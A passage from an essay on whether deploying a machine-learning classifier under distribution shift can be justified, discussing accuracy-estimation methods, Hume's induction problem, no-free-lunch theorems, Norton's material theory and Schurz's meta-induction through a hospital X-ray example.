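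Other tools estimate the accuracy itself. One is average thresholded confidence (ATC), which *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (2023) describes as a simple method based on the probabilities that a classifier gives to its answers. For a classifier with 95% accuracy on the source data, the engineers find the confidence level that 95% of source cases exceed, then report the share of target cases above that level as the estimated target accuracy. This assumes that confidence has the same relation to correctness in both places. The assumption fails for the mark-reading classifier, which would be just as confident in world B as at the city hospital. ATC would therefore estimate its accuracy in world B at 95%, although it is right half the time there.

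*Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) adds a second signal, how evenly the model's answers are spread over the classes. It relies on the observation that, across many test sets, models with more evenly spread answers tended to be more accurate. This correlation could mislead a hospital where 1% of the patients have pneumonia, because an accurate classifier would answer "no pneumonia" almost every time. The method also assumes that the source and target have the same classes.

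*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most careful of these tools. It tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than the user is willing to tolerate.

1. The developer sets aside some labelled source cases that it used for neither training nor testing. For each one it records signals from the model's output, such as its highest class probability and the gap between its top two answers.
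2. It fits a simple statistical model that turns these signals into a probability that the classifier's answer is correct.
3. It computes the average of these probabilities on the ordinary test set and on the user's unlabelled cases.
4. A statistical test starts from the assumption that the user's average is too low. The filter returns "suitable" only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption, and otherwise "inconclusive".

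With too little data, the filter returns "inconclusive" rather than approving the model, which is the right default. If the estimated probabilities are accurate on average in both environments, the filter wrongly approves a model at most 5% of the time (or whatever rate the user chooses). Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is the weak point, because nobody can ensure accurate probabilities in the target environment without assumptions about how the environments differ, and there is no guarantee without accurate probabilities. Their suggested correction requires the user to supply a small set of labelled cases.

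The filter did well in their experiments, even without that correction. They ran nearly 29,000 trials on satellite images of land use, including images from new periods and regions. The filter never returned "suitable" in the about 8,400 trials where the classifier's accuracy had dropped by more than 3 points. This is good evidence that the method can detect natural covariate shifts, but it is weaker than the number of trials suggests, because the trials reuse 46 sets of user images and three training runs of one model. Pouget and colleagues also say that the filter covers only covariate shift and assumes that users supply representative data. In world B, the mark-reading classifier would produce the same signals as at the city hospital, so the filter would approve it, given a tolerated drop of 5 points and enough X-rays.

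### What labelled target cases settle

A few labelled X-rays from the regional hospital would settle which world we are in. A correct answer from the classifier is 1.9 times as probable in world A as in world B (95% against 50%), and a wrong answer is ten times as probable in world B. If the odds start at 4 to 1 for world A, the city hospital's million X-rays leave them unchanged. But if the regional hospital labels 20 X-rays and the classifier gets 19 right, the odds rise to about 79,000 to 1. If it gets 10 right, they fall to about 1 to 4 million.

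Twenty cases are enough only because the example allows just two possible accuracies. If the accuracy could be anything, the ordinary margin of error applies, which is about 30 points for 20 cases and 4.3 points for 1,000. As before, the X-rays also have to be picked at random and labeled in the way the hospital cares about, and the regional hospital now has to do both. But the calculation doesn't depend on the city hospital or require any assumption about how the two hospitals differ, so it covers concept shift as well as covariate shift.

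Rare diseases remain a problem, as in any test set. If 1% of the regional hospital's patients have pneumonia, 1,000 random labelled X-rays will include only about ten cases. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies this problem in systems that return a list of possible diagnoses, which must include the right one at a set rate for each disease. A system can always meet this requirement by listing every diagnosis, but then its answers are useless. The paper compares three kinds of evidence: labelled source cases, unlimited unlabelled target cases, and a labelled sample from the target. If both inputs and labels may have shifted, someone has to measure the inclusion rate in the target or justify it with a further assumption.

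Sometimes nobody can get the labels in time, or ever. Pouget and colleagues give the example of models that predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, where the answer may not be known for years. Spelda and Stritecky discuss models that reconstruct images of distant objects in space from sparse radio-telescope data, and past climates from traces such as ice cores and tree rings. Scientists train these models on simulated or present-day data and can't visit the place or period to check the results. In such cases the uniformity judgement must rest entirely on background knowledge.

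Any labels the regional hospital has describe cases it has already seen. Suppose it labels 1,000 X-rays from March and finds an accuracy of 95%. In April, staff might keep assigning patients to scanners as before, or a new manager might tell them to use whichever scanner is free. The March X-rays are equally probable either way, so the two-worlds argument applies again, with March as the source and April as the target. This is Hume's problem of induction, and labelling more X-rays from March doesn't solve it. Labelling a fresh sample every month would limit how long a failure could go unnoticed, but between samples the hospital would still rely on its judgement that its patients, scanners and staff had not changed in a way that matters.

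## Do the problem of induction and the no-free-lunch theorem leave every deployment unjustified?

A hospital that expects April's X-rays to resemble March's is reasoning in a way that the philosopher David Hume examined in 1739 and again in 1748. In one of his examples, we expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us because similar-looking loaves have done so before. Hume accepted that everyone reasons like this, but he asked what argument supports it.

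### Hume's dilemma

In the reconstruction given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, the step from old loaves to new ones presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Commentators call this the uniformity principle. Hume argued that nobody can establish it:

1. Every argument is either demonstrative, meaning that it uses pure reasoning and its conclusion could not be false, or probable, meaning that it draws on experience.
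2. No demonstrative argument can establish the principle, because we can imagine the course of nature changing without contradicting ourselves.
3. A probable argument for the principle would be circular, because every argument from experience already assumes that "the future will be conformable to the past".

Hume thought habit leads us to expect past patterns to continue. Someone who has always felt heat near flames comes to expect heat on seeing a flame. Scholars disagree about whether he thought such expectations were unjustified or only that reasoning doesn't produce them, but most have read him as a sceptic.

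Mathematics alone can't get around step 2, even if we ask only for a proof of what will probably happen. Hume showed that nobody can prove the next loaf will nourish us, and a proof that it probably will needs an assumption about how the next loaf relates to past ones. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, holds only for i.i.d. cases. Whether next month's X-rays will come from the same distribution as last month's depends on patients and scanners, so mathematics can't prove it. Someone has to argue for it from experience, which leads to step 3.

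### The circle in learning theory

Spelda and Stritecky make this argument about the first tier, the human inference about environments. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics behind the margin of error, can't justify this inference because its guarantees require the training cases, the test cases and the cases in use to be i.i.d. or at least exchangeable. Anyone who assumes this about X-rays that nobody has taken yet is already making an inductive inference about them, so using the theory to justify uniformity would be circular.

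Exchangeability is the weaker assumption, but it doesn't remove the circularity, as a small calculation shows. X-rays are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Suppose again that the regional hospital gives world A (95% accuracy) a probability of 80% and world B (50% accuracy) a probability of 20%, so the mark-reading classifier has an 86% chance of being right about its first X-ray. If it is right, world A becomes more likely, and the classifier's chance of being right about the next X-ray rises to about 90%. So from the hospital's point of view, the results are not independent. But "right, then wrong" and "wrong, then right" each have a probability of 8.8%. The regional X-rays are exchangeable with each other, so early ones are evidence about later ones.

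For one city X-ray and one regional X-ray, the chance that the classifier is right about the city one and wrong about the regional one is 0.95 × 0.14 = 13.3%, while the chance of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.86 = 4.3%. Swapping the hospitals changes the probability, so the two X-rays are not exchangeable. They could be exchangeable only if the hospital already expected the classifier to do equally well in both places, which is what the hospital hoped the theory would show.

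Spelda and Stritecky cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's general claim that such probabilistic justifications are themselves inductive inferences. They conclude that nobody can justify a contract as reliable without arguing in a circle, so they propose using Schurz's theory of meta-induction to justify it as the best available option.

The circularity argument is sound, but it applies to every prediction based on past experience. It gives the regional hospital no more reason to reject the classifier than to stop using its thermometers, which have also been shown to work only in the past. The hospital needs to know which deployments have better support than others, and it can't learn that from an objection that applies equally to all of them.

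The circle also matters less when people control the sampling. Suppose an engineer uses a random number generator to pick 1,000 X-rays from last year's archive of 30,000 and labels them. Because she picked the sample at random, she can say what the other 29,000 are probably like without any theory about the hospital. She still assumes that the generator works as it did before, but that is much safer than assuming uniformity between two hospitals. Spelda and Stritecky argue that a model trained on data from a single distribution can support at most a prediction about the next environment, not a generalisation about many, and only if nothing has changed in how the data arise.

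### No free lunch

In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert proved a theorem that resembles a mathematical version of Hume's argument. If we count a model's errors only on inputs absent from its training data, and average over every possible way of labelling those inputs with equal weight, then every learning algorithm has the same average error. People call this a "no free lunch" theorem because an algorithm can do better than the others only by relying on an assumption about the world.

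For example, suppose X-rays differ only in whether they have the scanner's mark and whether they show a cloudy patch in the lung, which gives four kinds. In the training data, X-rays with both features show pneumonia, X-rays with neither are healthy, and the other two kinds, mark only and patch only, never occur. Each of these unseen kinds could be pneumonia or healthy, so there are four possible labellings. The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers on the two unseen kinds.

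| True label of "mark only" | True label of "patch only" | Follow the mark | Follow the patch | Always answer "pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pneumonia | pneumonia | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| pneumonia | healthy | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| healthy | pneumonia | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| healthy | healthy | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Average | | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Following the mark and following the patch both fit the training data perfectly, while always answering "pneumonia" gets the healthy X-rays wrong. Yet all three have the same average accuracy on unseen X-rays, however many there are. For any unseen X-ray, half of the possible labellings make it a case of pneumonia and half make it healthy, so either answer is right in exactly half of them. A held-out test doesn't change this, because once the engineers have checked the test labels, those X-rays count as seen, and accuracy on the rest still averages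 50%.

Spelda and Stritecky use the no-free-lunch theorem to connect the two tiers. They argue that nobody has a reason in advance to expect one learning algorithm to be more accurate than another without assuming that distribution shifts are rare.

### What the equal weighting assumes

Wolpert's theorem seems to contradict the margin of error for a held-out score. According to the margin of error, a score like the city hospital's 92% on 10,000 X-rays is probably close to the truth, but according to the theorem, the classifier's average accuracy on unseen X-rays is 50%.

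Both results are correct. If all labellings are equally likely, each X-ray's label is in effect a coin toss. Almost every labelling would give the classifier a test score near 50%, and that score would be accurate. The probability of scoring 92% or more would be below 1 in 10^1,500. Someone who believed all labellings were equally likely would have to treat the city hospital's result as a fluke and still give the classifier a 50% chance of being right on the next X-ray. But someone who initially gave even one chance in 10^1,000 to a world where the classifier labels 92% of such X-rays correctly should now be practically certain of it.

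So the equal weighting amounts to assuming that what people have seen is no evidence about what they haven't, which is far from neutral. Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald make this point in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021). The theorem treats a learning algorithm as something that turns data alone into a classifier, so any preference it has between classifiers that fit the data equally well looks like an unjustified assumption built into the algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that many standard algorithms also take a model class as input, which is the set of classifiers that the engineers allow as candidates. The engineers express their assumptions about the problem by choosing this class. The algorithm then looks for a good classifier within it, and some algorithms provably do this better than others.

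Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the candidate with the fewest training errors, has a guarantee of this kind. Suppose the class contains 1,000 classifiers and the training set contains 40,000 X-rays.

1. By the corrected margin for many models, there is a 95% chance that the training errors of all 1,000 classifiers are within about 1.15 points of their expected errors.
2. The chosen classifier makes no more training errors than the best one in the class, because the algorithm picked it for having the fewest.
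3. Its expected error is therefore at most 2 × 1.15 = 2.3 points above that of the best classifier in the class.

This guarantee holds for every distribution that could have produced the X-rays, so it doesn't depend on assuming that some labellings are more likely than others. An algorithm that picked the classifier with the most training errors would have no such guarantee. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are therefore right that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't make all algorithms equally unjustified. But if every classifier in the class is poor, the algorithm will still pick a poor one, because it only finds one that is nearly as good as the best in the class.

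It helps much less when the target differs from the source. Suppose the class contains only two rules, "follow the mark" and "follow the patch". ERM will almost certainly choose the mark, since it is the more accurate rule at the city hospital (95% against 85%). In world B, the patch is as accurate as before but the mark is right only half the time, so the regional hospital gets a classifier 35 percentage points less accurate than the patch rule. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only the city hospital. Engineers could have protected the regional hospital by leaving the mark out of the class, but they would have needed to know something about how hospitals use scanners, which they could not have learned from the city's X-rays.

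### Norton's local facts

That kind of specific knowledge is central to a different response to Hume, by the philosopher of science John Norton. In *The Problem of Induction* (2021), he argues that the problem arises only for people who believe in universal rules of induction, such as "if some As are B, infer that all As are B". Such a rule must be justified either by itself, which is circular, or by another rule, which then needs its own justification. Norton denies that such rules exist. On his material theory of induction, facts about a particular subject warrant inductions about that subject.

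Norton's standard example is bismuth. Some samples melt at 271°C, and chemists infer that all samples do. A few samples are enough because chemical elements are generally uniform in their physical properties. Some risk remains, since an element such as sulphur has several forms with different melting points. An inference of the same logical form would be foolish for candle wax, whose melting point depends on the recipe. Norton quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who wondered why one instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion while thousands are sometimes too few. According to the material theory, the reason is that the background facts differ.

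Three facts could justify inferring from the city hospital's 92% that the model will perform similarly at the regional hospital. The first is that both hospitals use the same model of scanner with the same settings, so the same lung should produce nearly the same image. The second is that doctors in both regions refer patients for X-rays at the same stage of illness, so the mix of mild and severe cases should be similar. The third is that both hospitals record pneumonia by the same criterion. People can check these facts in equipment lists, referral guidelines and a sample of patient records.

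Each fact supports only part of the inference. The hospitals have the same scanners in both world A and world B, so matching equipment does not rule out the failure in world B. The regional hospital would also need to know that its staff assign patients to scanners the way the city hospital's staff do. Listing the facts makes this gap easier to notice than a general appeal to "similar hospitals" would.

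### Does the problem come back?

One objection is that these facts need support too. The engineers infer from earlier scanners that two scanners of the same model produce similar images. That is another induction, so it needs another fact to warrant it. The philosopher John Worrall complained that "the accreditational buck has to stop somewhere". Thomas Kelly imagined someone about to make their first induction, who knows only particular observations and so has no general fact that could warrant it. Schurz and Paul Thorn argued that each warranting fact has to be more general than the last, so that the theory ends up needing something as broad as Hume's uniformity principle.

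Norton replies that the supporting facts don't form such a ladder. He traces the support for the conservation of energy through a lecture that the physicist Hermann Helmholtz gave in the winter of 1862–63. Helmholtz went through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric currents, and found that energy was conserved in each. The support for each finding came from ordinary experiments and other parts of physics, not from increasingly general principles. Norton says that scientists can begin the first induction by adopting the fact they need as a hypothesis, provided that they later find independent support for it or give up the conclusion.

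Norton admits that a network like this contains circles. Einstein's equation identified mass with energy, so evidence for the conservation of either now supports the conservation of the other. But he holds that a circle does harm only if it produces a contradiction or leaves the matter undecided. Using a universal rule to justify itself does leave the matter undecided, because bad rules can be justified the same way. Norton borrows an example from Wesley Salmon, in which a psychic uses a crystal ball to confirm that crystal balls predict the future.

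This is a good answer for physics, where thousands of independent results constrain each other. Far fewer results constrain a claim about a hospital's referral practice, and a new manager could quickly change that practice. Norton says that justification may be only partial in a young science, while some of its hypotheses still lack support. A hospital can treat "our referral practice matches the city's" as a hypothesis to check later, but the classifier will already be classifying patients' X-rays before that check is done.

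A second difficulty is whether the person making an inference has to know the facts that support it. Ruth Weintraub objected that if someone reasonably believed bismuth was not an element, their belief about its melting point would not be justified, however uniform elements really are. Norton answers that his theory is about which facts support which conclusions, and that people's beliefs are a separate subject. That may be a fair limit on a theory of inductive logic. But a hospital director has to make a decision, and if nobody has compared the scanners, she is not entitled to assume they are the same, even if they are.

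### A role for Norton beside optimality

In their 2024 *Synthese* paper, Spelda and Stritecky give the material theory a definite but limited place in machine learning. Large neural networks can fit almost anything, so countless functions would match the same training X-rays and disagree about new ones. They first ask what justifies relying on the function that training happens to produce. The usual theoretical bounds on error are too loose to help with networks of this size, and one kind even grows with the amount of data while the measured error shrinks. A preference for simpler functions would not be enough either, because "simpler is better" is a universal rule and would need a justification that covers domains nobody has examined.

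Spelda looks instead to pruning, a procedure that fits a general-purpose network to one particular domain:

1. Engineers train the full network and delete a fraction of its connections, those with the smallest weights.
2. They reset the remaining weights to their values from before training, or from an early stage of it, and train again.
3. They repeat this until the network is small.

The small network can often match the accuracy of the full one, but only if it starts from the original weights. New random weights don't work as well, so small size alone doesn't explain the success. According to the "lottery ticket hypothesis", the large network contained a lucky combination of connections and starting weights that suited the data. Spelda interprets this in Norton's terms, as moving the risk of error from a general design to facts about the domain. Some of these facts hold for more than one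 dataset. Small networks that researchers found with one set of natural photographs also performed well when trained on others, as long as the task was still to name the object pictured.

The paper acknowledges that the justification requires the training cases, the test cases and the cases in use to be i.i.d. draws from the same fixed distribution. If they are not, the local facts have become unstable. Spelda therefore uses Norton's theory for learning from a stable source and Schurz's optimality for choosing between models when the distribution may shift.

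The regional hospital's question therefore still falls under optimality, unless the hospital has separate grounds for assuming uniformity. Pruning can't provide those grounds, because a connection that detects the scanner mark reduces errors on city X-rays and would probably survive. But the paper may be too restrictive, since Norton's examples don't depend on i.i.d. sampling. Chemists can generalize from bismuth samples that weren't drawn at random because they know what elements are like. Similarly, if the regional hospital's scanner makes every image 10% brighter, the two distributions differ, but an engineer who knows this can correct for it. Local facts can therefore warrant some inferences across a shift if people know what has shifted.

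### Track records for an opaque model

For many models, nobody knows which features they rely on, so it is hard to tell which local facts matter. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, the philosopher Juan Durán (2023) argues that people can still be justified in believing the output. He starts from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. Most people can't explain how their eyes work, but they are justified in believing what they see in good light. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people generally already take this attitude to machine learning without stating it.

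Durán adds that we can judge whether a model is reliable without examining its inner workings, by looking at three kinds of indicator. Technical indicators include validation against real data and a history of successful use of the same methods. Scientific indicators include the involvement of experts and agreement with established knowledge. Social indicators include open debate among researchers about whether to accept the results. None of these guarantees reliability, and how much each matters depends on what the model is used for.

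Durán illustrates why a test score is not enough with a notorious network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to separate "criminal" from "non-criminal" faces. They trained it on about 1,850 identity photographs, about 730 of which showed people convicted of crimes or wanted for them. It achieved an AUC of 0.954. When they shuffled the labels and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had not simply memorised arbitrary labels. Durán grants that the original may have sorted the photographs well. But criminality depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and nothing in the research on crime supports reading it from a face. He concludes that the score gives no justification for believing that anyone is a criminal.

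Durán's favourable example is a BenevolentAI system that searched biomedical data and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, for treating COVID-19. The system drew on existing knowledge about genes, diseases and drugs. Researchers then argued about the proposal in public. Some warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, and the lead researcher agreed that people with weakened immune systems shouldn't receive it. Durán thinks these later arguments help justify accepting the result.

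This is a practical answer to the opacity of models, and the regional hospital could use it as a checklist, but it does not solve Hume's problem of induction. Norton points out that a process's past reliability does not guarantee its future reliability. He thinks this problem is especially hard for reliabilists because they may not know what the process is. Durán's indicators reduce this second difficulty because people can inspect them, but they do not justify inferring future reliability from past reliability.

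### The comparison with drug trials

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody fully understands. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that they should be able to rely on medical AI in the same way. According to Ratti and Zuchowski's *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, he pointed to three features that drugs share with trained models. People know that a drug is associated with an improvement but not always what causes the improvement, they don't derive the drug's effect from a theory, and they often can't explain how it works. Doctors still establish that drugs are effective by running randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, and the same method might work for models.

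Researchers have since run such trials. In one, Lång and colleagues randomly assigned 80,033 women attending breast cancer screening to have their images read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. The first results showed similar cancer detection rates in both groups and much less work for staff in the AI group. The trial is better evidence than a held-out score because it measured how people and software performed together in actual screening.

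Ratti and Zuchowski doubt that the comparison proves as much as it seems to. The three shared features are obstacles to knowledge. Medical researchers learned from practice that randomised trials work for drugs in spite of these obstacles, so the shared features alone give no reason to expect trials to work for models. They think the comparison is more useful as a source of research strategies than as proof that a particular test will work.

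The comparison also has a weakness that Norton's theory makes easy to see. Doctors can often use a trial result in another country because human bodies process a drug in much the same way everywhere, and they investigate when they have reason to think some patients differ. A classifier also depends on scanners, record-keeping and referral habits, which vary much more. Diseases change too. Ratti and Zuchowski imagine a model that has learned to recognise COVID-19 by cough, fever and loss of smell. A perfectly conducted trial early in the pandemic could have supported it, but the virus mutated and the typical symptoms changed.

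### Whose track record?

Durán acknowledges that a system may be reliable in one context and not in another. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. American hospitals bought it, although journalists reported that IBM had exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched the judgement of local doctors.

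Before the outcome is known, someone has to decide which past cases count, and the answer can change completely with that choice. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Take the X-ray classifier, which succeeded in eight of its ten earlier installations, and suppose that the regional hospital is small and has the same make of scanner as the city hospital.

| Earlier installations that count | Number | Share where the score carried over |
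|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 10 | 80% |
| Small hospitals | 4 | 50% |
| Hospitals with the same make of scanner | 5 | 100% |
| Small hospitals with the same make of scanner | 1 | 100% |

All four rows draw on the same ten installations, and the regional hospital belongs in every row. The narrowest class resembles it most closely but contains only one hospital. Counting more carefully won't settle which row to use, so a vendor could truthfully quote the 100% and a sceptic the 50%.

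The two failures both happened at small hospitals with another make of scanner, so we can't tell from the record whether hospital size or the scanner caused them. Someone would have to find out what went wrong. If the classifier failed because the other scanners produce images with a different contrast, the regional hospital has good reason to rely on the five successes. But if it failed because small hospitals send their sickest patients elsewhere, the matching scanner is no reason to expect it to work at the regional hospital, and its success at the one small hospital with that scanner may have been luck.

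## Can deployment be justified as the best available choice instead of a reliable one?

The regional hospital can't tell from ten earlier installations whether its own chance of success is 50%, 80% or 100%. Spelda and Stritecky think that any such figure rests on a circular argument. They want people to stop claiming that a model is reliable and claim only that they chose it by a procedure that does about as well as the best alternative. They say this optimality-based contract is the only viable version.

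The idea goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, quotes his analogy of a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a gravely ill man, but knows that if there is any remedy, it is an operation. Reichenbach thought this was enough to justify operating. The doctor claims only that nothing else has a better chance, not that the operation is reliable. Reichenbach defended induction in the same way, arguing that if any method of prediction works, induction will.

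Reichenbach's argument had a gap, because a clairvoyant might foresee events that follow no pattern and so succeed where induction failed. He replied that we could infer by induction from her successes that we should trust her, but, as Bakshi notes in *Identification and Indetermination in Meta-Induction*, he gave no argument that anyone could carry out such a strategy. Schurz fills the gap with what he calls meta-induction, which applies induction to the track records of prediction methods instead of to the events themselves.

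### Three rounds of meta-induction

Spelda and Stritecky use a version that combines the predictions of all the methods in a pool:

1. Each method predicts the next outcome with a number between 0 and 1.
2. Each method gets a weight of e^(η·s), where s is its total score so far. The combined prediction is the weighted average of all the predictions.
3. Once the outcome is known, each method scores 1 minus its loss, for example the distance between its prediction and the outcome.
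4. The scores go into the totals, and the next round begins.

The number η sets how strongly the weights respond to past success. With m methods and n completed rounds, η is √(8 ln m / (n + 1)), so it shrinks as more rounds are completed.

Suppose the pool contains two models that estimate the probability of pneumonia, one from the scanner's mark and one from the cloudy patch. An outcome of 1 means the patient has pneumonia.

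| Round | Weight of mark / patch | Mark predicts | Patch predicts | Combined prediction | Outcome | Scores: mark / patch / combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% / 50% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.10 / 0.80 / 0.45 |
| 2 | 24% / 76% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.90 / 0.30 / 0.44 |
| 3 | 47% / 53% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.20 / 0.90 / 0.57 |
| Total | | | | | | 1.20 / 2.00 / 1.47 |

The patch model does better in round 1, so most of the weight moves to it, but the mark model does better in round 2. After three rounds the patch model leads, and it would get 72% of the weight in round 4. The combination is 0.53 points behind the patch model, and the regret is this shortfall per round, 0.18 points.

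### A limit on regret

Spelda and Stritecky take from Schurz a limit on how large the regret can be after n rounds with m methods:

best method's average score − combination's average score ≤ 1.78 · √( ln m / n )

For two methods after three rounds the limit is 0.86, which is almost no help. With ten methods it falls as follows.

| Rounds | Largest possible regret per round | Largest possible shortfall in total |
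|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0.085 | 85 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 270 |

The regret per round goes to zero in the long run, although the total shortfall can keep growing.

The proof is short if we know n in advance and keep η fixed. Every method starts with a weight of 1, and after each round we multiply its weight by e^(−η·loss). This gives the same shares as before, because the score is 1 minus the loss. Let L be the combination's total loss and L* the best method's.

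1. At the end, the total weight is at least the best method's own weight, e^(−ηL*).
2. In each round, the total weight shrinks by a factor equal to the weighted average of e^(−η·loss). By the inequality in step 2 of the proof of Hoeffding's bound, that factor is at most e^(−η·(average loss) + η²/8).
3. The combined prediction's loss is no greater than the weighted average of the methods' losses. So after n rounds the total weight, which started at m, is at most m·e^(−ηL + nη²/8).
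4. Comparing steps 1 and 3 and taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ (ln m)/η + nη/8.

Setting η to √(8 ln m / n) limits the regret to at most 0.71·√(ln m / n) per round. If n isn't known beforehand, η can change from round to round. The limit then holds at every round, but the constant rises to 1.78.

The only average in this proof is over the methods' weights, so the proof holds for X-rays from any hospital in any order, even if an adversary picks them. The margin of error for a test score needed i.i.d. cases because it came from averaging over the cases that a distribution could produce.

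The guarantee's conditions concern the rules of prediction and scoring. Losses must lie between 0 and 1, and the loss from the average of two predictions must never exceed the average of their losses (this is called convexity, and step 3 uses it). Somebody must also record every outcome and know what each method predicted.

The guarantee also requires that the predictor be free to predict an average of the methods' predictions. Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* why yes-or-no answers break the guarantee. Suppose the pool has two methods, one that always answers "pneumonia" and one that always answers "healthy". The outcome could be the opposite of the meta-inductivist's answer in every round. One of the two methods would still be right at least half the time, so the regret would never fall below 0.5. If the meta-inductivist instead chooses an answer at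 random in proportion to the methods' weights, the guarantee holds on average, provided that the outcome doesn't depend on the random choice.

A hospital must either install a classifier or not. It could send each X-ray to a randomly chosen model, but hospitals rarely buy software that way. More often, people choose the top-ranked model. Spelda and Stritecky suggest that public leaderboards may already amount to meta-induction, but choosing the top model is a different strategy, which Schurz calls "imitate-the-best". It works well if the top-ranked method rarely changes. In the worst case, each method fails as soon as it ranks first, and imitate-the-best then does worse than every method in the pool.

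The limit is much tighter for some kinds of loss, such as logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a method assigned to what actually happened. Sterkenburg shows that, under this loss, ordinary Bayesian updating that starts with equal confidence in each method is a form of meta-induction. With ten methods, it assigns any history at least a tenth of the probability that the best method assigned, so its total loss never exceeds the best method's by more than ln 10, or about 2.3, even after a million rounds. This bound doesn't carry over to accuracy. For convex losses between 0 and 1 in general, no strategy can guarantee a regret that shrinks faster than √(ln m / n).

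### From track records to ordinary induction

So far the argument supports only meta-induction. To justify ordinary induction, such as expecting April's X-rays to resemble March's, Schurz adds the empirical premise that inductive methods have predicted better than clairvoyance, guessing and other non-inductive methods. Meta-induction means favouring whatever has the best record, so we should favour ordinary induction. Schurz says this isn't circular, because he has already justified learning from track records by mathematics alone.

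Sterkenburg thinks the argument accomplishes a lot but proves less than Schurz wants. We can favour a method without following its predictions. Suppose induction has 40% of the weight and many rival methods share the other 60%. If their predictions all differ from induction's, the combined prediction could be closer to theirs. The argument therefore justifies following induction only if induction has been so successful that it holds nearly all the weight. Even then, the justification holds only for now, since another method could overtake induction later. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, responds to this second limitation by trying to extend the account from the next prediction to general claims.

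Henderson denies that the argument justifies even the next prediction. If a coin toss happens to match the answer from careful scientific reasoning, that doesn't justify tossing coins. She accepts that justification can pass from one method to another if we have good reason to expect them to agree. But meta-induction succeeds by copying whatever works, while ordinary induction succeeds, when it does, because the world is regular. So she thinks their present agreement is no reason to call ordinary induction justified.

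I would put this less strongly for a hospital, which doesn't need the classifier to be justified in its own right. If the hospital uses a classifier because it has the best record, and will drop it when that changes, then the hospital is following meta-induction rather than agreeing with it by chance. But this defence covers only a hospital that keeps checking the record. Buying a classifier for five years with no review goes well beyond what either step supports.

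### What is in the pool

Optimality is always relative to a pool of methods, and new methods keep arriving. A guarantee that covers only existing methods does not show how a model compares with methods proposed later. In a follow-up paper, Sterkenburg (2019) argues that Schurz therefore needs a kind of optimality that can deal with an expanding pool.

*In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) cites a theorem that covers growing pools, provided that the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. Adding methods raises the limit slowly because it depends on the logarithm of their number. Going from ten methods to 1,000 makes it only 1.7 times as large. The theorem answers the mathematical worry well, but a new classifier still has no record. If developers replace their models every few months, the hospital may never have a long record for any model it can buy.

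Every model in a pool can also be bad. Suppose ten classifiers are each right between 55% and 60% of the time. The theorem guarantees that their combination will approach 60% accuracy, but a hospital that needs 90% should install none of them. Schurz acknowledges that an optimal method may be "the best of a bad lot", that meta-induction can't succeed without competent candidates, and that it is always reasonable to look for better ones.

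This matters more for Spelda and Stritecky, whose pool contains only machine learning methods, than for Schurz. Their comparison leaves out the option of not using machine learning. If the hospital adds its radiologists to the pool, and they are right 90% of the time, the combination's accuracy has to approach at least 90%. Optimality is a much more useful standard once the pool includes what the hospital would otherwise do. It still doesn't show that the combination can reach a required accuracy, since the radiologists may fall short of it too.

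### How many rounds does a hospital get?

Spelda and Stritecky want to record whether each target environment stayed uniform with its source, so each round is a whole environment. With ten methods and ten earlier installations, the limit on regret is 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 2,900 installations, or about 460 with the tighter limit that applies when the number of rounds is fixed in advance. Few products will ever have a record that long. The theorem is also about averages over many rounds, so it places almost no limit on what can go wrong in the regional hospital's single decision.

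Counting each X-ray as a round gives thousands of rounds quickly, but a change of environment can then do harm before the weights adjust. Suppose the mark model is right on 95% of the first 500 X-rays and the patch model on 85%. The mark model leads by 50 correct answers and has over 99% of the weight. The staff then start sending patients to whichever scanner is free, and the mark model's accuracy drops to 50%. The patch model now gains about 35 correct answers per 100 X-rays, so it needs about 143 X-rays to erase the lead. For most of that time, the combination relies mainly on a model that is right only half the time. The limit on regret still holds, because the combination had outscored the patch model before the change, but it does not protect the patients scanned afterward from these errors.

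These short-run losses conflict with Spelda and Stritecky's claim that following the method "can never deteriorate but only improve" how people select models. Their own upper limit on regret is positive for any finite number of rounds, and Schurz calls small short-run losses unavoidable. In the three-round example, the combination had scored 0.89 after two rounds, while the mark model had 1.00 and the patch model 1.10, so picking one of the two models at random and sticking with it would have scored higher. The claim is true only in the long-run limit, where the regret disappears.

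The record also has to be complete. Spelda and Stritecky recognise that many deployment results stay private, and they recommend public leaderboards that are carefully updated, even over long periods. This is sensible advice that would help with far more than meta-induction. But vendors have a reason to publish successes and withhold failures, and the theorem applies only to the scores in the record. If those scores are selective, the guarantee covers only performance on the selected cases.

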